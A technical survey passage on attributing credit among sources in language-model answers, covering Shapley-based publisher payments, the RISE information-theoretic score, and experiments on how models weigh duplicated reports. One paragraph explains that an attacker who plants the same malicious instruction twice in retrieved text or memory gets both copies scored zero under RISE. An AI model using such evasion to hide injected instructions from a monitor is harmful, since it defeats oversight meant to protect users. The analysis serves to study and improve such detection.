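Even without a reward for corroboration, an owner can gain by copying. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example with two sellers who offer identical data. The Shapley value pays each of them ½. If one seller offers the same data twice, there are three identical items, so that seller gets ⅔ and the other gets ⅓, although the extra copy gives the buyer nothing new.

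MaxShapley has the same weakness, since a publisher can gain credit by copying its own page. If two publishers each have a page graded 0.6 for the same point, each page gets 0.3. If one publisher then posts a copy, all three pages get 0.2, and that publisher collects 0.4. The total for the point stays at 0.6, so the extra 0.1 comes entirely from the other publisher, and sources for other facts lose nothing.

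Han and colleagues proved a general version of this result for every set function with diminishing returns in which a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. An owner's total Shapley value never falls as the owner adds copies, and it approaches what the original would be worth alone. Suppose the rival's page has a grade of 0.9 and the copier's has 0.6. With one page each, the rival gets 0.6 of the credit and the copier gets 0.3. If the copier posts four identical pages, the copier gets 0.48 and the rival 0.42, so the owner of the weaker page gets more credit.

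Any rule that pays identical pages equally and always pays out the full amount has the same problem as the Shapley value, because it must give three identical pages a third each. A remedy must therefore leave some money unpaid or use information beyond what the pages contribute, such as who owns them.

Han and colleagues' remedies leave some money unpaid. One is the Banzhaf value, a page's average contribution over all subsets of the other pages. Another is their "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to contributions to small sets, where redundant pages contribute the most. They also showed that leave-one-out scores are robust to copying. The table applies each rule to two owners who each start with one page graded 0.6. One of them then posts a copy.

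| Rule | Each owner before | Copier after | Rival after | Unpaid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Robust Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the first copy earns its owner nothing, and further copies reduce the owner's total. The first copy still halves the rival's payment, so a publisher could use one to hurt a competitor without reducing its own payment. Honest publishers also lose when many of them report the same fact. Ten such pages with a grade of 0.6 would together receive 0.012, or 2% of what the fact is worth.

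These remedies also fail if the search company scales the scores up to spend a fixed budget, because scaling the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley scores would again give the copier ⅔ of the money.

Another approach is to look for copies directly. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the remedy in *A Marketplace for Data* as a heuristic that lowers Shapley values for similar data. This heuristic could penalize two reporters who independently confirmed the same date if it were applied to web pages, and a copier could avoid part of the penalty by rewording the text.

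Owners gain much less from rewording their copies under Han and colleagues' remedies. If each reworded copy adds at most ε to any set that contains another copy, an owner with k extra copies gains at most (k + 1)ε more than with exact copies.

A third approach treats all of an owner's pages as a single unit. Both owners then keep 0.3 and nothing goes unpaid, but the search company has to know who owns each page. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) studies a "shell company attack", in which one group splits into several. Its example splits one of two equal groups of 100 training examples into as many as four. A publisher who did the same by posting the second copy under another name would again get ⅔.

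### Support and use

MaxShapley doesn't test which pages influenced the answer, so it is what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution, not contributive attribution. Suppose the model's answer that the bridge opened in 1932 comes from its training data, and neither the encyclopedia entry nor the newspaper article influenced it. Both pages state the year, so both get a grade of 1 and share the credit equally. They would get the same scores if the answer had come entirely from the encyclopedia entry.

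The method can also miss influence. A page that shaped how the model interpreted an ambiguous question gets no credit if it supports none of the key points. A key point that no page supports adds nothing to the total, but if the company still pays out its whole budget, the money for that point goes to the sources that support the other points.

The only evidence connecting the scores to the model's behavior is their agreement with full Shapley values, which come from generating new answers. This agreement shows that support and measured contributions often rank the sources similarly in these datasets. The comparison doesn't test the cases where they should differ most, such as questions the model can answer from memory. Patel and colleagues also instructed the model to rely only on the sources, which makes such cases less likely.

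Full Shapley values are an imperfect standard too, because they depend on a language model's grades for whole answers. In one example, given four relevant sources, the model answered that Connie May Fowler was "definitely" a memoirist and got a grade of 0.3. When an irrelevant source was added, it gave a nearly identical answer without "definitely" and got 1.0. The grades stayed the same over ten repetitions, so averaging would not remove the error. In any order that puts the irrelevant source right after those four, that source gets credit for the 0.7 increase. Grading each source separately avoids this problem.

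Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, value a set of sources by whether the model can answer correctly using only that set. They divide the credit by the least core, a rule that aims to give every group of sources at least as much credit as the group is worth on its own. When that is impossible, the rule makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. They argue that attribution methods, including MaxShapley, neglect whether creators are paid enough to stay.

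The two approaches can lead to very different payments. Suppose two pages state that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, only one page gives her government post, and the model needs both facts to answer.

| Rule | Each page about the film | Page about the post |
|---|---|---|
| MaxShapley | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value, counting only complete answers | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Least core | 0 | 1 |

MaxShapley gives credit for each fact separately, while the other two rules give credit for a complete answer. A complete answer requires the page about the post but only one of the two film pages, so the least core gives the film pages nothing. The least core doesn't prevent copying either. In the example with two sellers of identical data, it splits the full payment equally among the three identical items, so the copier again gets ⅔.

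Valuing sets by the answers they produce is also noisy. On one dataset that Harris and colleagues used, documents labeled as sufficient led to the correct answer only 64% of the time when the model read them alone, partly because some labels were wrong. The model could also answer from its own knowledge despite instructions not to, and one such answer could make a fair division look as unfair as possible. With 32 documents, Harris and colleagues' faster methods typically needed 64 to about 2,200 model calls per question, compared with 8,192 for the standard sampling method.

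There is an argument for paying publishers when their pages support an answer, even if the model did not use those pages. Otherwise, a publisher would lose income whenever a model had already learned the facts on its pages. But the same score can be wrong as an explanation of the model. When two pages both give the year 1932, changing the year in only one could reveal more than deletion does, but it would also make the model choose between conflicting sources.

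## RISE: crediting only what the rest of the context does not supply

MaxShapley divides the credit for a fact among all the pages that state it, whereas RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation) credits a unit of context only for information that no other unit supplies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE for prompts that contain repeated instructions, overlapping search results and old conversation.

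Sengupta and colleagues explain the idea with someone asking the way to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, person B repeats A's advice, and person C says to take the second right. The walker turns left. They want A to get the credit. B should get almost none because B only repeated A, and C almost none because the walker did the opposite of what C said.

### Conditional mutual information

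Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, on average. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that, over many prompts, an encyclopedia entry gives one of four equally likely opening years for a bridge, and the model repeats that year. Without the entry, the answer could be any of the four years, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the entry removes all of it, so the mutual information between the entry and the answer is 2 bits.

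*Improving Mutual Information based Feature Selection by Boosting Unique Relevance* (2022) describes conditional mutual information as the information two variables still share once we know a third. If a newspaper article always gives the same year as the entry, anyone who has read the article can already predict the answer, so the entry adds 0 bits of information about it.

For each unit cᵢ, RISE takes the information it gives about the output Y once all the other units are known:

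Δᵢ = I(cᵢ; Y | other units) = average of log [p(Y | cᵢ, other units) / p(Y | other units)]

The score is the unit's share of the total,

RISE(cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (Σ Δⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The average is over many prompts, because a unit that never changes carries no information. To estimate this average, Sengupta and colleagues propose turning each unit into a vector, recording the model's next-token probabilities, and applying a standard estimator to the data. They mention nearest-neighbor, variational and kernel estimators but do not say which one they used. Such estimates become less reliable as the number of conditioning variables grows, and RISE conditions on all the rest of the prompt. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a related score that conditions each feature on only a few closely related ones.

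RISE resembles a leave-one-out score measured in log-probabilities, but the two can differ when the context contains identical articles. Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.60 after one article and 0.84 after two identical ones. Deleting either copy lowers the log-probability by log₂(0.84/0.60), or about 0.49 bits. The conditional information of each copy is still 0, because the other copy contains the same text.

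So a unit can have no conditional information even though the model uses it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example with two inputs that are always equal and a function that averages them. Neither input adds information once the other is known. But changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, so the function depends on the first input.

### Two copies and no credit

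The RISE paper states as a corollary that two exact copies both score zero, because each can be recovered from the other. In the café example, A and B therefore both score zero. The formula treats them identically, so it cannot favor the person who spoke first. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge in the MCIR paper that statistical dependence alone cannot identify which of two exact duplicates is the original.

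The corollary also conflicts with a proposition in the same paper, under which adding a unit that is redundant given the existing context leaves every existing score unchanged. The paper does not discuss this conflict, so the following analysis is not taken from the paper.

The encyclopedia entry alone carries 2 bits, so its RISE score is 1. When the newspaper article, which always gives the same year, is added, both passages score 0. This follows from the corollary and is correct, since the entry adds no information beyond the article. The proposition, however, implies that the entry keeps its score of 1, because the article is redundant given the entry.

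The chain rule for mutual information shows where the proposition fails. If a new unit c′ is redundant given the existing context, then

new Δᵢ = old Δᵢ − I(c′; Y | the old units except cᵢ).

When a new unit is added, each existing unit's score drops by the amount of information the new unit would supply if that existing unit were absent. The scores are certain to stay the same only if this drop is zero for every existing unit, as it is when the new unit is irrelevant. For the entry, the drop is the full 2 bits.

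Because RISE reports shares, it can also give the lost credit to the wrong unit. Suppose A's advice in the café example is equally likely to be left or right, B always repeats it, and C's advice is independent of theirs. The walker always follows A when C agrees, and does so nine times out of ten when C disagrees.

| People giving directions | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
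| A and C | 94% | | 6% |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With only A and C, A carries 0.76 bits and C carries 0.05. When B repeats A, A's contribution falls to 0, and C's 0.05 bits become the whole total. RISE then gives all the credit to C, whose advice the walker nearly always rejects when it conflicts with A's. If the total were reported in bits, readers could at least see that the separate scores add up to only 0.05 of the 0.77 bits the three people carry together.

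This matters for one of the uses Sengupta and colleagues propose, watching for malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text or stored memory. They worry that other methods give such instructions too much credit when they are repeated. But if an attacker plants the same instruction twice, each copy scores 0 under RISE, even if the pair fully determines the output.

### Experiments with repeated prompts

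Sengupta and colleagues tested explanations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt, or added overlapping passages, and considered only cases where the answer stayed the same. They compared RISE with attention weights and with perturbation, which removes one unit at a time.

They measure stability in two ways, by the rank correlation between the scores before and after a change to the prompt, and by the overlap between the two lists of the five highest-scoring units. A third metric, Dup-Split, measures how far credit spreads over duplicates, and lower is better. The table gives averages over 20 examples.

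| Method | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE was the least stable of the three methods on both stability measures. It spread credit over duplicates less than perturbation did but more than attention did, although the paper presents low Dup-Split as RISE's main advantage.

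The appendix reports much better figures for RISE, with rank correlations of 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrasing and 0.72 for reordering, and Dup-Split values between 0.06 and 0.10. Averaging these could not give 0.31 or 0.50. The appendix results cover more examples, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Another test used 30 examples with overlapping retrieved passages. Sengupta and colleagues removed the two highest-scoring units, then the two lowest-scoring ones, and compared how far the log-probability of the answer fell. On average, removing the top units lowered it by 3.79 more than removing the bottom units under RISE, but by 3.15 less under attention. This is evidence that RISE's ranking is more faithful than attention's. The test shows no advantage for RISE over perturbation, however, which also scored 3.79 with the same reported spread of 5.48. The two methods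 also matched to four decimal places on a measure of how they split credit between overlapping passages. This is probably because RISE was computed here from single removals, and turning those effects into shares does not change their order.

A worked example in the paper raises a further doubt about what the experiments measured. Perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the question, while RISE-Lite, a lightweight version of the method, gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues treat the high score as a failure of perturbation, because removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. But a passage can answer many questions, so the question cannot be recovered from the rest of the prompt and should score high under RISE's own definition.

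RISE-Lite also gave 27% to the system instruction. If that instruction was the same in every prompt, its mutual information with the output was zero. RISE-Lite may therefore measure something other than the quantity in the formula.

### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation can be stable without being faithful. A method that always ranked the system instruction first, the question second and the passages last would have a perfect rank correlation, whatever the model did. Raskutti and colleagues similarly note that a conclusion about importance can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance.

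A faithful explanation may also need to change when the answer does not. Sengupta and colleagues treat any change in the scores as instability if the model's answer stays the same. But when the newspaper article is added alongside the encyclopedia entry, the answer remains "1932" and deleting the entry no longer has an effect, so a leave-one-out score that stayed the same would be wrong. The model's probability for "1932" may also change even though its printed answer does not.

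The RISE paper partly accepts this point when it defends the method's low rank correlation, arguing that RISE deliberately moves credit away from redundant copies. That defense is reasonable, but it conflicts with the proposition that redundant additions leave existing scores unchanged. Stability tests are more informative when we know which scores should change. Adding an irrelevant passage should leave the scores as they were, while adding a copy of the only useful passage should change any score that measures the effect of removing a single passage.

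### What a score of zero means

A RISE score of zero means that the unit is not needed given the rest of the prompt. The model may still have used the unit, and removing it along with other units that score zero may change the output.

This meaning is useful for shortening a prompt. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) explains that feature selection methods aim to give a feature no credit for information that another feature already provides, while some methods for explaining data aim to give it full credit. A selection method can choose one copy of the information and then reject the second, but an explanation that scores every unit against all the others doesn't choose one first, so it gives neither any credit.

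Sengupta and colleagues also propose a selector, but it makes the opposite mistake of crediting the same information twice. It always keeps the most recent units, scores each older unit by the information it adds to those, and keeps the K highest-scoring older units. The formula does not compare the older units with each other, so it can keep duplicates among them, although Sengupta and colleagues claim that it suppresses duplicates. Suppose the entry and the article each add 2 bits about the year, and a third passage adds 1 bit about the architect. With K = 2, the selector keeps both copies of the year and drops the architect. Recalculating the scores after each choice would fix this, because the second copy would add 0 bits once the first was chosen.

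Credit can also disappear when sources only partly overlap. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) describes two witnesses who both report that a thief is a man. One adds that he wore glasses, and the other that he wore a striped shirt. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects, one for each combination of sex, glasses and shirt. Together the witnesses supply 3 bits, which is enough to identify the thief. Given the other's report, each adds only 1 bit, so neither score includes the bit they share.

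Sengupta and colleagues call their measure "conditional unique dependence", but it also includes information that appears only when units are combined. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) separates the information from two sources into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, where the synergistic part requires both sources. Conditional mutual information is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts. If two passages supply no information alone but 1 bit together, each scores 1 bit, and the scores sum to 2. RISE therefore omits shared information and counts synergistic information twice. Leave-one-out scores similarly omit the contribution of passages that can substitute for each other and count the contribution of jointly necessary passages twice.

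Zeros are especially misleading when someone treats them as evidence about the model's memory. Trinh and colleagues' labeling rule counted every passage as stored knowledge if none had a positive leave-one-out score. Two copies that together supplied the whole answer could therefore make the model appear to have answered from memory.

### Scoring the copies as a group

The missing credit returns if we score the copies together. The appendix to the RISE paper defines the score of a group g as

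Φ(g) = I(all units in g; Y | units outside g).

The entry and the article together have a Φ of 2 bits, although each scores 0 alone. If the context also includes a passage that adds 1 bit about the architect, the group gets ⅔ of the credit and that passage gets ⅓. More copies of the year would not change these shares as long as they joined the same group, so grouping provides the stability described in the proposition. In the café example, treating A and B as one group restores the split of 94% to 6%.

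This conclusion is missing from the appendix because the proof there contains an error. For a group in which any one unit makes the others redundant, the proof equates the group's score with that unit's score. For two copies, this would mean that 2, the group's score, equals 0, the score of either copy. The error is assuming that if information adds nothing after a unit, the unit's contribution stays the same when that information comes first.

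A group's score is always at least as high as each member's score, contrary to a statement in the proof. By the chain rule, we can add up the group's information one unit at a time in any order. If unit i comes last, it contributes exactly Δᵢ, and the earlier contributions cannot be negative. The difference between the group's score and its members' scores is therefore a useful sign of hidden redundancy.

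A group score does not divide the credit within the group or show which copy the model read. An explanation could report that the two passages together supply the year and that either alone would be enough. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) takes a similar approach with BlockCIR, which scores correlated features as a block but measures their association with the output rather than conditional information.

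Finding the groups is the harder problem. Paraphrases are harder to match than exact copies, and overlap can go undetected, as it did in the rule-based systems discussed earlier. Testing every pair would take 4,950 scores for 100 units and would still miss facts stated three times, because removing any two copies leaves the third. A larger group is more likely to include every copy but locates the information less precisely.

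The largest possible group is the whole context. *Cited but Unused* tested whether removing it could show if a claim came from the context or from the model's memory. This gave an AUROC of 0.619 to 0.751 across the six models, somewhat better than leave-one-out scores. Even with the whole context removed, the model can still use what it learned in training.

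## How language models themselves count repeated evidence

Scoring copies of the same evidence as a group credits their information once, but each copy may still raise a model's confidence. If it does, a faithful explanation has to include the effect of the later copies.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked language models whether claims about invented people were true. One model, phi4, accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. An explanation that counted the three reports as one would not account for most of that rise.

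### Dependent reports with a known correct answer

To tell whether a model gives repeated evidence too much or too little weight, we need to know the correct weight. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built problems for which it can be calculated. Each problem has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two sources. Each source has its own reading of the state, which is right with probability a, and issues three reports of that reading. Each report independently reverses the reading with probability e. The model sees all six reports and estimates the probability that the state is 1.

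Each report is right 65% of the time. The problems differ in δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. When δ is 0, the readings are always right and the reports err independently. When δ is 1, reports never reverse the reading, so a source's three reports are effectively copies.

An independent report multiplies the odds of the state it names by 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. For three agreeing reports from one source, the multiplier is

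[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³].

At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the multiplier is 2.87. Since log 2.87 / log 1.86 = 1.70, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports. The last column below gives the correct probability after these three reports if both states were equally likely beforehand.

| δ | Worth of second report | Worth of third report | Worth of all three | Correct probability |
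|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two of the 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted at every level of δ. As δ rose from 0 to 1, it treated three agreeing reports as worth 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones. The last figure means that it gave three copies almost as much weight as three independent reports deserve. GPT-6 Luna under-counted, with weights of 0.67 and 0.78 at the two middle levels, and more than half of its answers repeated the starting probability given in the prompt. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, over-counted copies even more than Haiku did, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5 where 1 is correct.

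The two accurate models reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off and the open-weight models had no reasoning mode. The differences may therefore come from the settings as much as from the models. The prompt also gave a, e and δ and identified the source of each report, so the test measures how models weigh dependence they are told about, not whether they notice it. In a follow-up with 998 problems, Shao and colleagues withheld a and e and described the dependence in words. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in only 319 problems and Sol in only 435, although no model could be expected to match it exactly without the numbers.

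### Following a rule and improving an answer

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as right with probability r, here 0.65. They compared each model's answers with the rule's output and with the correct probability. In the table, error is the average squared distance from the correct probability, so a positive change means the instruction made the answers worse.

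| Model | Answers matching the rule at δ = 0 | Change in error at δ = 0 | Change in error at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | −0.014 | −0.003 |

Opus and Sol followed the rule perfectly and gave worse answers at δ = 0, because the rule discards four of the six independent reports. Haiku also followed it closely, but its answers improved when the reports were effectively copies, which it over-counts without the rule. Luna's answers improved at δ = 0 even though it barely followed the rule. Of the 165 times its answer matched the rule's, 164 were in problems where the rule gives the starting probability, which Luna often repeats anyway.

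Calculating the rule's own error doesn't require running a model. Counting all six reports as independent gives a smaller error than the rule at δ = 0 and 0.3, but a larger one at 0.6 and 1. Taking the majority of each source's reports also gives each source one vote, but its error at δ = 0 is 0.019, compared with 0.045 for using its earliest report.

With three copies from each source, Haiku counts nearly three reports per source under the ordinary prompt and one under the instruction. An explanation fitted to the model's behavior under one prompt would therefore not be faithful under the other.

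### More copies, other wordings, other outlets

Shao and colleagues always showed three reports per source, so their main test does not measure how a model's confidence grows from the first report to the third. Metales and colleagues varied the number of identical reports, using 80 false claims about invented people. No model accepted more than 1% of these claims when shown no report, so the leak was close to zero. The last column shows the acceptance rate noisy-OR would predict for three copies of a report, given the rate for one.

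| Model | One report | Three copies | Five | Ten | Noisy-OR for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Noisy-OR fits Flash, though Flash had almost no room to rise. Pro's increase from one report to three was not statistically significant, so a maximum might describe Pro just as well. For Llama and phi4, three copies had more than three times the effect of one, which neither noisy-OR nor a maximum can represent.

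But these figures are shares of claims, each answered only true or false. If a model's probability for a claim rose gradually from 0.4 to 0.6, its answer would still jump from false to true. We need the probabilities behind the answers to choose a form for an explanation.

The fall from three copies to ten is harder for every rule discussed so far to explain, because noisy-OR and the maximum can't decrease as copies are added, and neither can a sum that gives every copy the same positive score. Input length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of its ten-copy answers ended before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raises the acceptance rate only from 50% to 61%.

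Other details of the prompt also changed how much repetition mattered:

- With three copies from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.
- Three differently worded reports persuaded Pro every time, compared with 76% for identical ones. Llama went the other way, with 34% for different wordings and 71% for copies.
- A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. Pro then accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% after a single report without the note. It rejected the true claims too, so it was treating the note as a warning and not counting the story once.

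The way evidence is divided into records also affects how much weight language models give it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four models the same 160 words of evidence as one record or as four. Splitting text from a single source into four records raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. An attribution method that merges or splits passages before testing them can therefore change the effect it is meant to measure.

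Shao and colleagues discuss other tests with similarly mixed results. *Copies or Sources?* (2026) compares exact copies with model-written summaries. Shao and colleagues report that telling models about sources can also weaken the effect of documents that are not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) varies a source's past reliability, the quality of its current evidence and whether records share an origin. Shao and colleagues cite it as showing that models can recognize such cues without using them.

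Another option is to remove copies before the model reads them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model one report per group of detected copies, which lowered the share of copied lies it accepted by 0.10 to 0.24. If the detector finds the copies, an explanation that counts each group once is right about the whole system. Their detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none that a language model had reworded. Even with a 92% detection rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57.

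### Separate readings combined by a formula

Another approach weighs the evidence outside the language model. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes a design in which a model reads each source separately and returns a conclusion, a reliability category, a reason and a record of where the evidence came from. A fixed formula then combines the readings.

Wu's formula adds log-odds. Suppose a model reads n sources, and k of them lead it to assert a certain label. If it asserts a correct label with probability α and an incorrect one with probability β, independently for each source, then

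log-odds of the label = prior log-odds + k · log(α/β) + (n − k) · log[(1 − α)/(1 − β)].

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, each assertion adds 1.50 to the label's log-odds and each silent source subtracts 2.08. If the prior probability is 0.2 and two sources support the label, its probability is 0.39 when there are three sources in total and 0.001 when there are six. A noisy-OR over the supporting sources gives the same probability in both cases because it leaves out the silent ones. A noisy-OR cannot count evidence against a label, so CHAIN keeps separate scores for and against an event.

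Under noisy-OR, each additional, equally strong report raises the probability by less than the one before, but this isn't true of a log-odds sum when the starting probability is low. From 0.10, two reports that each add 1.5 in log-odds raise the probability first to 0.33 and then to 0.69, so the second report adds more than the first. Summing log-odds could produce part of the steep rise that Metales and colleagues found in Llama and phi4.

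Neither rule by itself prevents repeated evidence from producing near-certainty. In noisy-OR, each new report adds less than the one before, but for any fixed strength q above 0, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ still approaches 1 as the number of reports n grows. With q = 0.1, 44 reports are enough to reach 0.99. A plain log-odds sum also grows without limit if every report adds the same positive amount.

A discount for dependence can impose a limit. For m sources with a shared origin, Wu multiplies the evidence by 1/[1 + ρ(m − 1)], in the form given by Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. The m reports then count as

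m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. If ρ is 0, all of them count in full. If ρ is 1, they count as one report between them. For values in between, the total approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.3 no number of reports can count as more than 3.33.

In the next table, each rule starts from a probability of 0.5, and one report raises it to 0.65. For noisy-OR, this means a leak of 0.5 and a strength of 0.3.

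| Rule | One report | Three | Ten | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds sum | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Log-odds with ρ = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Bara shows that the discount is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors and equal correlations. It is only approximate for the yes-or-no reports that Shao and colleagues use. At δ = 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.70 independent ones, but the discount with ρ = 0.3 gives 3/1.6 = 1.88.

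Bara tested the discount on readings by a small language model, which estimated a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. When a formula treated repeated readings of the memo as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading but only 26% of the time with 32. With the discount, that rate stayed between 85% and 94%. The test evaluates formulas for pooling a model's estimates and does not show how a model weighs several reports in its own context.

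The discount also requires knowing which reports share an origin, and a model can't determine that from their text alone. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability that the reports are right is 0.70 if the second copied the first and 0.845 if it is independent. As Bara points out, any single estimate based only on the reports must be off by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases.

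Wu's experiments do not test the log-odds formula, because the system combined its readings by adding hand-set weights of 0, 0.3 or 1 and asserted a label when the sum reached 1. Four long sources with no grounded reason for their label therefore add up to 1.2 and pass, even if they copy each other. A second study also divided the work, this time to predict outcomes before they were known. Its small neural encoder combined with decision trees scored 0.921 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.805 for a hand-built baseline. That result supports dividing the work but does not show how to count copies.

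A fixed formula makes the combining step easy to explain, because it shows each source's contribution directly in log-odds. But the readings may still depend on each other. Wu's model takes a summary of earlier sources as input when it reads a new one, so deleting one source could change the readings of later ones.

Separate reading also works less well when facts are useful only together. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), pooling probabilities from separate readings gave the exact answer when the readings were independent given the true state. But on a task that required combining specifications held by different agents, pooling was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model given the specifications themselves was right in all 60.

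### Choosing the form from the measured response

Since models respond to copies in different ways, an explanation method should measure the response before assuming a shape for it. Let vₙ be the probability of the original answer with n copies in the context and everything else unchanged. Three measurements, with no copies, one and two, already separate the main candidates. The useful quantity is the second copy's effect divided by the first's,

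g = (v₂ − v₁) / (v₁ − v₀).

If effects add on the probability scale, g is 1, and under the maximum rule it is 0. Noisy-OR with leak λ and strength p gives vₙ = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ, so each copy adds 1 − p times as much as the previous one and g = 1 − p. The first two measurements fix p at (v₁ − v₀)/(1 − v₀), so the third can test whether noisy-OR fits. If effects add in log-odds, each copy changes the log-odds by the same amount. When g is negative or clearly above 1, none of the three probability-scale forms fits.

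In an invented example, a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.10 without the newspaper article, 0.46 with one copy, 0.66 with two and 0.80 with three. We fit each form to the first two values and use it to predict the other two.

| Form | Two copies | Three copies | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive in probability | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| Additive in log-odds | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Noisy-OR, p = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
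| Maximum | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Measured | 0.66 | 0.80 | |

Noisy-OR is the best choice for this model. If the model had stayed at 0.46, the maximum would have been the right form.

The chosen form should also hold for subsets that mix copies with other sources. Suppose an independent report from the town archive raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.37 by itself, a strength of 0.3. Noisy-OR then predicts 0.62 for the archive report with one copy of the article and 0.77 with two. If the model gives 0.62 in both cases, the second copy matters only when the archive report is missing, and a single noisy-OR is wrong for this context. The explanation method should therefore fit each form on some subsets and compare errors on the rest.

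The experiments above suggest that the test should record probabilities instead of printed answers and keep the original prompt's outlet names, record boundaries and instructions. It should also cover as many copies as the context contains, because a curve fitted to three copies would have missed the drop at ten. If the order of the copies does not matter, testing k identical copies takes only k + 1 measurements instead of 2ᵏ. If no simple formula predicts the held-out subsets well, the explanation can report the measured probabilities for the group.

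A log-odds form with a fitted discount, ρ, can cover the range between counting every copy and counting them once, but the fitted ρ describes how much the model discounts repeated reports, not how dependent the reports are. Haiku gives three perfectly dependent reports a weight of 2.9, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01 if it weighs a single report correctly. A faithful explanation of Haiku would use that value, while someone deciding how far to trust the reports should use a ρ of 1.
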